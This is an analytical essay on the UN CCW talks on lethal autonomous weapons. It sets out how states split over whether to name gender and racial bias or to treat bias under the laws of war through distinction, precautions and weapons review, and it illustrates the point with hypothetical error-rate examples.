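# Bias in the UN talks on autonomous weapons: naming gender and race, or applying the laws of war

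## The talks, the law and the meanings of "bias"

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human action, though states still dispute the exact definition. States discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva also disagree about what kind of problem bias is. Some want any agreed text to name gender, race and other social biases. Others accept only wording tied to duties already in the laws of war, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters and checking new weapons before use.

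### The forums

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that has separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings for three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Every party may attend, as may states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups. Since 2024 the group's task has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result becomes a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, kept the draft elements in a working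 document called the rolling text.

The GGE decides by consensus, which in UN practice means that a decision passes when no state formally objects. A single delegation can therefore stop a paragraph, a report or a negotiating mandate. In September 2026 the Chair reminded delegates that their report was "what we collectively can agree to", not a sum of everyone's wishes, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Earlier that week, another United Nations transcript shows, the United States had gone through its objections to a long series of draft paragraphs, including the two on bias, and had called resolving them "essential to reaching consensus this week". The group adopted its report on 4 September. In November Russia blocked the step to formal treaty negotiations, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a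 machine accountable’* (2026). The consensus rule also affects wording, because a precise term that one government cannot accept may be dropped in favour of a looser one that each government can read in its own way.

A second track opened in 2023, when the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and a majority is enough to pass a text, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The majorities have been large. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 161 states behind the resolution of late 2024, and 163 voted in favour on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But these resolutions are recommendations. The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, called on the CCW's parties in Geneva to work towards completing their elements "with a view to future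 negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A majority in the General Assembly can therefore put pressure on the GGE but cannot insert the word "gender" into the GGE's text.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the argument about bias concerns three of its duties.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that those who plan or launch an attack must take to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. A weapons review is a state's check, before using a new weapon, on whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Delegates usually also mention proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian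 harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain.

All of these appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey are not parties to it, but distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind them as customary law, which states accept as obligatory whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC notes show that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, cites both the customary rule on proportionality and the Protocol's article in its submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the American delegation referred to "existing rules of IHL like distinction, proportionality, and precautions in attack", and did not treat them as binding only on other states.

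Weapons review has a narrower legal basis. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review new weapons, but whether customary law requires the same of other states is contested. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. In the same session, Turkey objected when the Chair used Article 36's wording in the draft, because "my country is not party to that protocol". A proposal to deal with bias through weapons reviews therefore relies on a treaty obligation for most states and on voluntary practice for some militarily important ones.

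In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), delegations provisionally agreed that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The duty of distinction, for example, binds the people who decide to use a weapon, not the weapon itself.

### Four things that delegates call bias

To a statistician, bias means skewed data, where a sample differs systematically from the population it represents. ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million photographs widely used to train image recognition, is a well-studied case. More than half of its images came from the United States and the United Kingdom and less than 3 per cent from China and India, according to research that Chandler (2021) reviewed in *Does Military AI Have Gender?* for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Data can also be skewed in ways that don't involve gender, race or any other social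 grouping. For example, a tank detector trained only on desert photographs will do badly in snow.

Social bias is a pattern in a system's data, design or use that reproduces unequal treatment by gender, race, age, disability or similar traits. It can exist even when the data are statistically sound. Chandler points out that a sample may model the population accurately and still carry gender bias, because the population is itself unequal. Her example is a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. A 2016 study found that it was twice as likely to class Black people as high risk. The company behind it answered that its method was accurate and that the differences reflected social inequities. That answer addresses statistical bias but not the complaint about social bias. Social bias can also come from sources other than the data. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm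 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace bias in military AI to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to use.

"Unintended bias" is the GGE's own general term for skew that a system's makers did not intend, and it names no affected group. Under the December 2025 draft, states should take measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". GCSP's *Legal Implication of Bias Mitigation* observes that the phrase had already appeared in several governments' and international organisations' ethical principles for military AI. Because the term depends on what the makers intended, it covers the tank detector in the snow but, on its plain wording, leaves out a prejudice that somebody programmed on purpose. Stop Killer Robots would prefer "algorithmic bias", its delegate told the GGE (*Box IV*, 2026).

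Automation bias is a human fault, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily. *AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) distinguishes bias in AI from bias towards AI. The December draft addresses automation bias in a separate line, and the United States has called it "fundamentally a challenge for personnel". A crew can approve everything an excellent classifier proposes, or check every output of a badly skewed one. When a weapon fires without further human action, no operator approves each shot, so the misplaced trust occurs earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on.

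These differences matter legally. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, cautions against uncritically adopting terms such as "bias mitigation", because they may not match the standards that IHL and human rights law already set. Mitigating bias means reducing it, but the IHL principle of distinction forbids attacking civilians, so a state that attacks fewer of them than before still violates it.

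### A system that looks for men of fighting age

A hypothetical sensor system might treat being male and of fighting age as a sign of being a fighter. That assumption is older than machine learning. SIPRI (2024) points to literature on people who made this assumption themselves, including Sarah Shoker's 2021 book on "military-age males" in drone warfare and Kevin Jon Heller's article on signature strikes, which are attacks on people identified by a pattern of behaviour rather than by name.

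Most autonomous weapons in service do not raise the question of bias. They engage missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), though the ICRC sees those constraints loosening. In the best-known possible exception, drones with autonomous target recognition may have hunted down retreating forces in Libya in 2020, a UN panel reported the following year. Chandler notes that it is unclear whether a remote operator was involved, and that there is no information about the model the weapon used.

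Such a rule could enter a system through its training data, and Chandler takes the war in Afghanistan as a possible source. Gender and age were deciding factors there in whether forces treated a person as an acceptable target, so a model trained on the records would probably learn to mark men of fighting age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants. In her words, "The data would fix a contingent determination as a rule." Deleting the columns for sex and age might not help, since clothing or other apparently neutral features can carry the same information.

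Whether this is a data fault depends on the records. If soldiers labelled every man they killed as a fighter, whether or not he was one, the labels are wrong and better ones would change the output. But the records may be right. Suppose a district has 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are men of fighting age, and 100 of those men are the only fighters. A system that marks every man of fighting age finds all 100 fighters, but it also marks 2,400 civilians, who make up 96% of the people it marks. The data correctly show that every fighter in this district is a man of fighting age, but that is almost no help in judging whether a given man of fighting age is a fighter. More data of the same quality would not fix the inference.

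The designer still chooses whether sex and age count at all, how heavily, and what else the sensors must detect (a weapon, a uniform, someone firing) before the system engages. The talks still cover a weapon whose parameters are set by hand, because the GGE on LAWS draft counts a system as a LAWS even when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. But setting them by hand changes the kind of bias, because a designer who deliberately writes the rule has built in an intended social bias.

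The breach of distinction occurs when the attack is made, not when the system is built, although a competent weapons review should stop the system before then. Attacking a man solely because of his sex and age is a breach, because neither is a legal ground for targeting anyone. People may be targeted if they belong to a fighting force or participate directly in the fighting, and under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A civilian death does not by itself prove a violation, though, because commanders who verified a target as far as was feasible and were honestly mistaken may have met their duty. That is one reason why Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect bias to affect precautions especially. A commander who knows the figures for the invented district and relies on the rule alone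 has not verified the target.

The crude rule is unlawful on any view, so both camps in Geneva could condemn it. A milder version is harder to judge. Suppose the system attacks only people who appear to carry a rifle, but needs less evidence of a rifle to attack a man than a woman. A farmer with a long tool on his shoulder is then at greater risk than his wife with the same tool. Whether an attack on him breaches IHL depends on what the attackers knew and checked. The risk is unequal either way, and a reviewer who checks only the total number of errors could miss it.

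The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on LAWS whose target profile, the description that the system compares with its sensor data, represents people. Its reasons go beyond bias. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, so even a system that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could select someone it is illegal to attack.

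### Errors in two directions

In a UNIDIR factsheet, Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho write that systems may miscategorise civilian men as combatants and misidentify women as non-human objects. Chandler gave examples of both errors in Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased*, during the 2021 dispute over whether to mention gender and racial bias. A system might not recognise a woman of colour near a military fortification as human, or might mistake a group with partly covered faces, including women and children, for men of fighting age.

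The evidence for the second failure comes from civilian products. Chandler's 2021 review found that voice recognition, image detection and machine translation all recognised men at higher rates than women. The UNIDIR factsheet presents a review of 133 AI systems in which 44 per cent showed gender bias and 26 per cent showed both gender and racial bias, but Chandler, citing the same figures, describes all 133 as biased. If that description is right, the percentages show how often each kind of bias appeared among systems already known to be biased, not how common bias is in AI generally. UNIDIR acknowledges that there is less research on military systems. The civilian record makes both failures plausible in a weapon, but it does not show how often they occur in any existing weapon.

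The effect of failing to recognise a person depends on the weapon's task. If the system targets people, a person it does not recognise is safer. If it targets vehicles and holds fire when it detects bystanders, it will attack a truck when it fails to recognise the woman standing beside it. Failing to recognise a person also needs a different remedy from taking a civilian man for a fighter because of his sex and age. Training on more faces from the region should help the system recognise the woman, but it would not protect a civilian man next to her, whom the system would identify more reliably as male and of fighting age.

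## Social bias: the case for naming gender and race

In 2021 ten states raised gender and racial bias in a joint working paper for the GGE. Seven were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay). The other three were Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ten states wrote that weapon systems "are not neutral" and that the data sets behind their algorithms "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". They added that this has implications for compliance with international law.

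### The steps of the argument

The case for naming gender and race in an agreed text begins with how people build and use a system. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) traces bias in military AI through every stage of that process. A collection of photographs may show more male physicists than female ones. The people who label the pictures and choose which features count have their own assumptions, often unconscious. Once the system is running, people act on its output, and their actions become data for later versions. If a surveillance program flags one neighbourhood too often, soldiers search it more and find more weapons there than in places they never search. Their records then seem to confirm that the program was right.

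These patterns matter in a weapon when they change what it attacks. The rule about men of fighting age is the clearest case, but social patterns can also affect how a system classifies buildings. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) give the example of a targeting aid whose makers assumed that Western buildings, such as churches, were typical of all civilian objects. The system might then fail to recognize a protected place of worship built in another style.

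Error rates also differ between groups. Bode cites the 2018 Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial programs labelled faces as male or female. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Bode wrongly describes these errors as failures to recognise faces. Errors in labelling gender are more relevant to weapons, because a system that used such labels to pick out men of fighting age would take some dark-skinned women for men. The figures describe 2018 products working on clear portraits, so they do not show how a drone's sensor performs in 2026.

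The case also rests on the claim that the general duties in IHL don't require states to look for such bias. In a hypothetical test, a system observes 10,000 civilians, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. It wrongly marks 90 people in the majority as fighters, or 1 per cent, and 100 in the minority, or 10 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the overall error rate of 1.9 per cent will not learn that a civilian in the minority is ten times as likely to be marked. Article 36 requires its parties to review a weapon but not to break the results down by group. Bode reports that the systems in which researchers later found gender bias had worked acceptably in testing.

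Supporters conclude from this that a text should name the traits. That does not quite follow, because a clause could require separate results for every sizeable group in the area of use without naming any. The practical reason for naming some is that a reviewer who is free to choose the groups may choose none. The 2021 formula leaves out disability and age, although age is one of the two traits in the fighting-age rule, but the word "including" keeps the list open to them.

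### The debate of August 2021

The Chair's paper for the GGE's August 2021 session repeated the ten states' sentence on data sets almost word for word. The fullest account of what followed is Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*. Ray Acheson, a campaigner at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom who wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, treats opposition to the sentence as a stalling tactic. Chandler, writing in Global Observatory that September, confirms that some states opposed the reference and asked for more research, but does not name them. The description below of which states took which side therefore relies on Acheson.

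Thirteen states supported the sentence: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Venezuela. The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also supported it. Seven more states (Costa Rica, El Salvador, the Holy See, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Uruguay) had raised concerns about gender, racial or other bias the previous week, but Acheson does not list them as supporting the sentence. The Holy See's statement that year was about a different kind of bias, which could arise without any prejudice in society. The Holy See warned that a self-learning system might develop an unidentified bias and mistake its targets.

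India, Russia and the United States opposed the sentence. They argued mainly that there was too little information and that the GGE needed to discuss the matter further. India added that, if programmed "correctly", data sets could "remove any biases". Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom took a middle position. They allowed that data bias might be a concern in some circumstances, said more study was needed, and asked the Chair to change the text accordingly.

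Panama answered that the harms were neither abstract nor theoretical. Palestine pointed out that a victim of data bias in other fields may be able to seek justice, while a person killed because of it cannot. It also asked whether the governments that wanted more studies would stop developing autonomous weapons until the studies were available.

Research on military systems really was thin, as Chandler conceded at the time, so Acheson is too quick to call the request for more study "classic denialist strategy". But the Chair's sentence began with the modest claim that data sets *can* perpetuate or amplify social bias, which the civilian record was already enough to establish. More research was needed to show how often or how badly this happens in weapons, though the Chair made no claim about either. The sentence's ending, that such data sets "thus have implications for compliance with international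 law", was more doubtful. Whether a skewed data set leads to a breach depends on what the weapon does and what its users check, so a state could accept the first half and reasonably want the second half reworded. Acheson's summary doesn't show whether any of the seven cautious states made that distinction.

At least one of these states shifted its position soon afterwards. Blanchard and Bruun note that in June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence described discriminatory outcomes from "algorithmic bias or skewed data sets" as a particular concern with AI-enabled military systems. They also count France, by 2024, among the states calling for action on gender and racial bias in the data behind autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 called for the "equitable" use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the position the United States took in Geneva, because "equitable" implies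 fairness as well as accuracy.

### What the objections leave standing

Bode gives two reasons for applying findings of bias in civilian systems to weapons. Much of the technology comes from civilian companies that increasingly work with armed forces, and the methods, such as machine learning, are the same. She adds that military data may be worse, since they may come from a single conflict and one type of operation. These are good reasons to expect some bias, but they give little basis for estimating its size, because the same method does not have the same error rate on a passport photograph and on a thermal image of a figure 800 metres away. An armed force could show how large the bias is in its own systems by publishing test results for each group.

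India's claim about programming is partly right. Engineers can rebalance a data set that includes too few people from some groups, and designers can refuse to treat sex as a sign that someone is a fighter. But rebalancing would not fix the fighting-age rule, which can go wrong even with accurate records. Bode thinks technical fixes will not be enough, since programmers choose what to measure and tech firms employ few women, minorities or people over 40. Even if India were entirely right, that would be no reason to leave bias out of a text, because states could then use correct programming to meet a duty to remove it.

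A sensible clause on social bias would apply wherever a system has to classify people or civilian objects, even if it never deliberately targets a person. Many autonomous weapons attack objects, which is a further objection to such a clause, and requiring a demographic audit of a missile-defence system would waste time. But a weapon aimed at objects may still have to detect bystanders, or recognise a mosque or a clinic.

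### From a sentence to a duty

According to SIPRI, the ten-state group began with six members in early 2021 and had thirteen by the end of the year. In August 2022 eight of the ten, along with Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, submitted a complete treaty text, Argentina and ten other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Palestine and Peru did not sponsor it.

Article 3, section 3 turned the 2021 observation into an obligation. Each party would have to make sure that its weapon systems do not use any data set that can entrench or amplify social bias, and the section gives gender and racial bias as examples.

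Read literally, this section is very strict. The test is whether a data set *can* amplify bias, and almost any large collection of data about people can do so in some use. A state that followed the wording could hardly train a system to recognise people at all. The section also refers to "weapon systems" without the word "autonomous", although Article 1 limits the protocol to autonomous weapons.

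Yet the section covers only data. A designer who writes the fighting-age rule by hand relies on no data set and so does not violate the section, although the draft separately bans autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The section also includes no procedure for a state to show that it has complied. Article 4 comes closest, since it requires a review of each weapon for compliance with international law. For a party to the protocol, that law would include the ban on biased data, so the reviewer would have to invent a test for biased data and apply it.

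Another joint paper that August, with many of the same sponsors, referred to "unintentional social biases". Like "unintended", the word "unintentional" leaves out deliberate prejudice, which Article 3 of the draft protocol would have covered if it was in the data.

### The 2024 working paper

Gender bias stayed on the GGE's agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was missing from its final documents, according to UNIDIR's *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). In March 2024 a different set of states submitted a working paper on the subject, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* (WP.5). Bode describes the session on this paper as the group's most substantive debate on bias up to then.

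Sources disagree about who submitted it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, as does the introduction to Bode's article, published the week after the session. Blanchard and Bruun, writing in December, add Austria, Belgium and Uruguay. Cho (2024), in *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, mentions ten states without naming them, as does UNIDIR's announcement of the event where Cho spoke. Six is evidently too low, most likely because more states signed after the first version circulated. The tenth may be Luxembourg, which helped to host the UNIDIR event, but that is a guess.

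The paper says there is growing documentation of "examples of gender and racial biases in AI" and that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Both phrases also appear in Chandler's 2021 article. The sponsors were therefore still relying largely on the evidence from civilian AI that India, Russia and the United States had found insufficient three years earlier.

Proposed remedies were less developed than analysis of the problem. In its announcement that August, UNIDIR said that concrete suggestions for resolving or mitigating these biases remained "under-studied and under-discussed", especially for military AI. The most specific proposal dates from 2021, when Chandler recommended a gender audit of military AI, covering design, testing and deployment. Evaluators would check data sets and algorithms for different outcomes by gender, age, race and ability, and would consult experts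 on gender and race throughout a system's life. They would also monitor data collected for wartime relief to prevent its later use for targeting. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Mexico asked in 2026 for tests in realistic conditions, citing potential algorithmic bias as one reason.

An audit of this kind would have exposed the tenfold difference in the invented test, but it would still need a standard for judging which differences matter. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that "bias in military AI" should mean skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. The word "unjustifiably" matters because if an enemy force recruits only men, lawful attacks on it will kill almost only men even if the weapon is unbiased. An auditor would therefore need to compare how often the system wrongly marks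 civilian men and civilian women, rather than simply count the dead by sex.

### Feminist foreign policy

The dates give little support to the idea that the demand to name gender comes from governments with a feminist foreign policy, meaning one they have formally declared to be guided by gender equality.

| State | Feminist foreign policy | August 2021, according to Acheson | Sponsor of the 2024 paper |
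|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2014, dropped in 2022 | Asked for more study | No |
| Canada | 2017, for aid only | Not listed | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 2018 | Raised bias, not listed as backing the sentence | Possibly |
| France | 2019 | Asked for more study | No |
| Mexico | 2020 | Backed the sentence | Yes |
| Spain | 2021 | Not listed | No |
| Netherlands | 2022 | Asked for more study | No |
| Chile | Announced 2022, published 2023 | Backed the sentence | No |
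| Germany | Guidelines in 2023 | Not listed | Yes |

Of the thirteen states that backed the sentence in August 2021, only Mexico had a feminist foreign policy. Sweden, which had invented the label, wanted more study, and so did France. The backers without such a policy included the Philippines and Palestine. The Holy See, which has none either, had raised bias a week earlier, and Chile adopted the label only after it had taken its position. The match between policy and position was somewhat closer in 2024, but still only three of the nine sponsors that Blanchard and Bruun name (Canada, Germany and Mexico) had declared a feminist policy of some sort.

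Support for a new treaty explains more of the 2021 line-up. Five of the thirteen backers belonged to the group of ten, which wanted a new protocol, and Austria was calling for "clear legally binding rules", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). But it does not explain Canada's support. In 2021 Canada submitted a joint contribution with Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which backed the Chair's sentence. In 2024 it sponsored the paper on bias and also put its name to draft articles that the United States supported. A government can evidently want the text to name social bias and still prefer the American approach to the rest of it.

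### A ban on weapons that target people

Many campaigners want to go beyond mentioning bias and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group named after the weapons-review provision, complained that the rolling text did not engage properly with anti-personnel systems. It argued that states would have to do so to address discrimination arising from biases in design.

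Human Rights Watch records that in 2021 the group of ten, like the campaigners, wanted a protocol prohibiting anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The draft that eleven states submitted a year later does not include this prohibition. It would outlaw systems designed to attack outside meaningful human control and systems that cannot comply with IHL, but a weapon in neither category could still select people as targets. The ICRC, which also supported the sentence on bias, proposes its own ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

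The demands to reduce bias and to ban the weapons rest on different ideas of what is wrong. A duty to reduce gender and racial bias rests on the assumption that an acceptable version of the weapon might exist, one that makes few errors and spreads them evenly. Equal error rates would not satisfy someone who objects to any machine selecting a person to kill. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, given at a UN side event in October 2025, Acheson (2025) said that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. If that is so, it supports both remedies, but the case for a ban does not depend on it.

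A ban would also make much of the argument over wording unnecessary. If no LAWS could lawfully target a person, no state would have to prove that its system assessed men and women, or two ethnic groups, equally well as targets. The remaining bias would affect whether weapons aimed at objects detect people nearby and recognise legally protected buildings. For states that want to keep anti-personnel systems available, a clause naming gender and race is a smaller concession than a ban.

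## Bias as a compliance problem: distinction, precautions and weapons review

States that resist a clause on social bias can accept that a biased weapon could kill the wrong people. They can still argue that IHL already deals with such killings, and that a text on LAWS should help armed forces comply with it. According to a United Nations transcript, the Philippines told the GGE in September 2026 that it saw two camps, one holding that IHL alone should govern LAWS and the other wanting further guardrails.

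The argument for relying on IHL is that it governs an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. On this view, a bias matters when it leads a weapon to attack civilians. The rules on distinction and precautions already cover those attacks, and testing and weapons reviews are meant to catch the fault before anyone uses the weapon. If this is right, a separate rule on social bias is unnecessary. No delegation has made the argument in exactly this form, but most of it appears in American, British and Russian positions.

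### The United States

The United States has held the premise about technology since the GGE first met. It wrote in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the law of war provides "a robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons". Two years later, it called existing IHL comprehensive and described testing and legal review as essential to implementing that law (United States, 2019).

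In 2018, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* presented new technology as a way to reduce civilian casualties, while noting that such casualties do not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law. Another US paper that year, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, discussed a Pentagon directive on "unintended engagements", in which force harms people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. That category would include a civilian killed because of skewed data, as well as one killed because of a software fault. Under this approach, biased data is one cause of failure among many, and the victim's sex or race does not affect the classification.

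The United States has also treated some bias as useful. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the full SIPRI report that Bruun and Bo published in August 2025, cites an American statement to the GGE in March 2024 for the view that a system's inclination can be intentional and militarily justified. The report's own example is a weapon programmed to look for one type of enemy tank. It cites Austria at the same meeting for the opposite view, that bias is a defect by definition. Under the American usage, an unqualified instruction to reduce bias could mean making a weapon worse at finding its target, so it makes sense to ask for a qualifier.

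### The Draft articles and Canada's two papers

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States turned the argument into a legal text in March 2023, the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. Article 1 calls for considering design features and precautions that could "mitigate the risk of harm to civilians and civilian objects". Its examples include limits on targets, area and duration; measures against automation bias in operators; and measures to reduce "unintended bias" in the AI the weapon relies on. The articles do not name gender, race or any other social trait.

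Legal reviews, under the same article, should consider whether the weapon can comply with distinction and proportionality. Under later articles, the commander must aim at military objectives and should weigh expected civilian harm in light of how well the autonomous functions perform. The text creates no legal obligation (Article 7). Its recommendation on bias is also mild, because Article 1 recommends only that states consider the measures, and a state that considered reducing bias and decided against it would still have followed the article.

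The sponsors again submitted draft articles under the same title in 2024, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them, according to Reaching Critical Will. Czechia joined in 2025, bringing the number of sponsors to eleven, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

In 2024 Canada sponsored both the Draft articles and the working paper on gender and racial bias, and the two positions are compatible. SIPRI cites the working paper, and a Canadian statement of March 2024, for the view that attention to bias is key to complying with IHL. It also cites the paper in support of checking for bias in weapons reviews and training personnel to detect it. The Draft articles do not rule out either measure. The working paper also identifies some of the people likely to suffer from a bias, which the articles do not specify.

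There is little sign that Canada wants a new duty not to discriminate. Wanting one would conflict with the articles, which disclaim new duties. In September 2026 Canada asked for changes to five paragraphs of the GGE's draft, none of them about bias. It also wanted to delete a reference to ethical considerations, arguing that IHL does not oblige armed forces to consider ethics. Canada seems to regard the facts about gender and race as information a state needs to comply with IHL, rather than as a separate moral standard.

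### The United Kingdom and Russia

Britain's domestic policy is broader than the text it sponsors in Geneva. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers legal and ethical use in separate chapters, with distinction, proportionality and Article 36 reviews under law. Bias appears in a list of challenges, as a risk of "disproportionate harms for certain groups of users". Read literally, "users" means the ministry's own people, not the people a weapon might attack.

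According to *The UK's AI Principles*, the ministry's ethical principles concern harm to anyone affected by a system and require the ministry to ensure that its systems do not result in "unfair bias or discrimination". A government can hold its own forces to an ethical standard without wanting it in an international instrument, but this standard makes it harder for Britain to argue that "discrimination" is too vague a word for armed forces to work with. In September 2026 the British delegation backed several American edits, including a proposal to move automation bias into the section on accountability. A second United Nations transcript shows that it did not comment on the paragraph about unintended bias.

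Russia is not a sponsor of the Draft articles, and in 2024 it submitted its own working paper on its approaches to LAWS. In two statements in September 2026, it asked for changes to ten paragraphs of the draft but did not mention the two on bias. In 2021 Russia had opposed the Chair's sentence on gender and racial bias, so its silence in 2026 may mean that it could accept "unintended bias", or only that it had larger objections.

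Russia came close to a pure compliance argument when it objected to another paragraph of the draft, which would have prohibited states from manufacturing or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. It called this "nonsense", arguing that the duty to review weapons already prevents such systems from reaching production. The duty has that effect only if states carry out competent reviews. Ukraine told the same session that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no effective review procedure, while some states outside it do.

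Russia also asked the group to restore a passage from 2019 on risks to consider during design and use. The passage lists civilian casualties, unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention bias.

### The American amendment and the replies

In September 2026 the American delegation said that the two paragraphs on bias "are not related to IHL". On its own, the remark is hard to reconcile with the Draft articles, in which the United States had listed reducing unintended bias as a way to protect civilians. But the delegation went on to connect bias to IHL, so it was probably objecting to the drafting.

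Its amendment would have states mitigate unintended bias that may increase the risk that LAWS will "identify, select, and engage civilians or civilian objects". It would delete "prevent" as a duplicate of "mitigate", and "as much as possible" on the grounds that state practice is at too early a stage to warrant the phrase. The amendment is broader than the Chair's text in one respect, since it adds "other technological components" to data sets and AI models as places where bias can occur. The argument about early practice resembles the American objection of 2021 that too little was known, but by 2026 the main objection was legal.

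Ireland replied in general terms and did not mention bias. It complained that some speakers had cut nearly every paragraph back to the minimum that the law already requires, and said that "IHL is a floor, not a ceiling". Its example was the CCW's Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, which contains technical design requirements that general IHL does not. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a CCW text may only restate existing law, but it does not show that a rule on bias would be worth adding. Ireland also noted that many of the disputed paragraphs say "should", so they would not oblige anyone to go beyond IHL.

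Ukraine agreed with the United States that bias belongs under IHL but, unlike the United States, concluded that the paragraphs should say "must". It said that mitigating bias is part of the precautions that armed forces have a duty to take. If bias can lead a weapon to attack civilians, as the United States supposed in its amendment, it is odd to leave states free to do nothing about it.

Ukraine's argument still needs a limit, because the law requires only feasible precautions. Peru's proposal to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible" would supply one. Combining Ukraine's verb with Peru's qualifier would come close to the existing law on precautions, although neither state proposed doing so.

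A bigger difficulty is that the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on attacks, while bias may enter a system years earlier, at a contractor's office. SIPRI says the duty "arguably" reaches back to design and includes using sufficiently representative data. Until more states accept that reading, the case that this duty applies is stronger for the commander who uses a system than for the company that trains it.

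On the substance of the amendment, Norway did not think that reducing the risk to civilians was the only purpose of mitigating bias, but it was willing to include that purpose as an example.

### Two systems with the same error rate

A hypothetical test shows how much these wordings matter. Two systems each observe 1,000 civilian men and 1,000 civilian women, so every time they flag someone as a fighter, they are wrong.

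| System | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 2.1% |
| B | 21 | 21 | 2.1% |

System A is twenty times as likely to flag a civilian man as a civilian woman. The principle of distinction alone gives no legal basis for treating the two systems differently. It protects every civilian, but it sets no numerical limit on errors and has no rule about how they should be distributed between groups.

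The reason for A's pattern could matter, however. SIPRI reports that experts disagree on how specific a target profile must be, and that some think IHL gives armed forces broad discretion. But it concludes that an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors would exceed that discretion. If A flags men because its makers treated being male as a sign of being a fighter, its errors come from such a criterion.

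The difference between the systems matters more for precautions, because the civilians near a real target are rarely half men and half women. Around a building site with 500 civilian men, A would wrongly flag about 20 people and B about 10. Around a maternity clinic with 500 women, A would wrongly flag one and B about 10. A commander who has to limit civilian harm needs these figures to decide which system to use and where. Even a state that cares only about the number of civilians killed, and not about equality, therefore has a reason to test separately for men and women.

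A weapons review could produce the figures and attach conditions to each system's use, unless it looked only at the overall rate. SIPRI suggests that reviews test for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups, but this is not evidence that reviewers do so now.

The American amendment covers bias that may increase the risk to "civilians", but it is unclear whether that means civilians as a whole or any civilians. On the first reading, A's skew does not increase the risk, because B makes just as many mistakes. On the second, it does, because men are in more danger from A than from B. States could adopt the amendment while disagreeing about which reading they had accepted.

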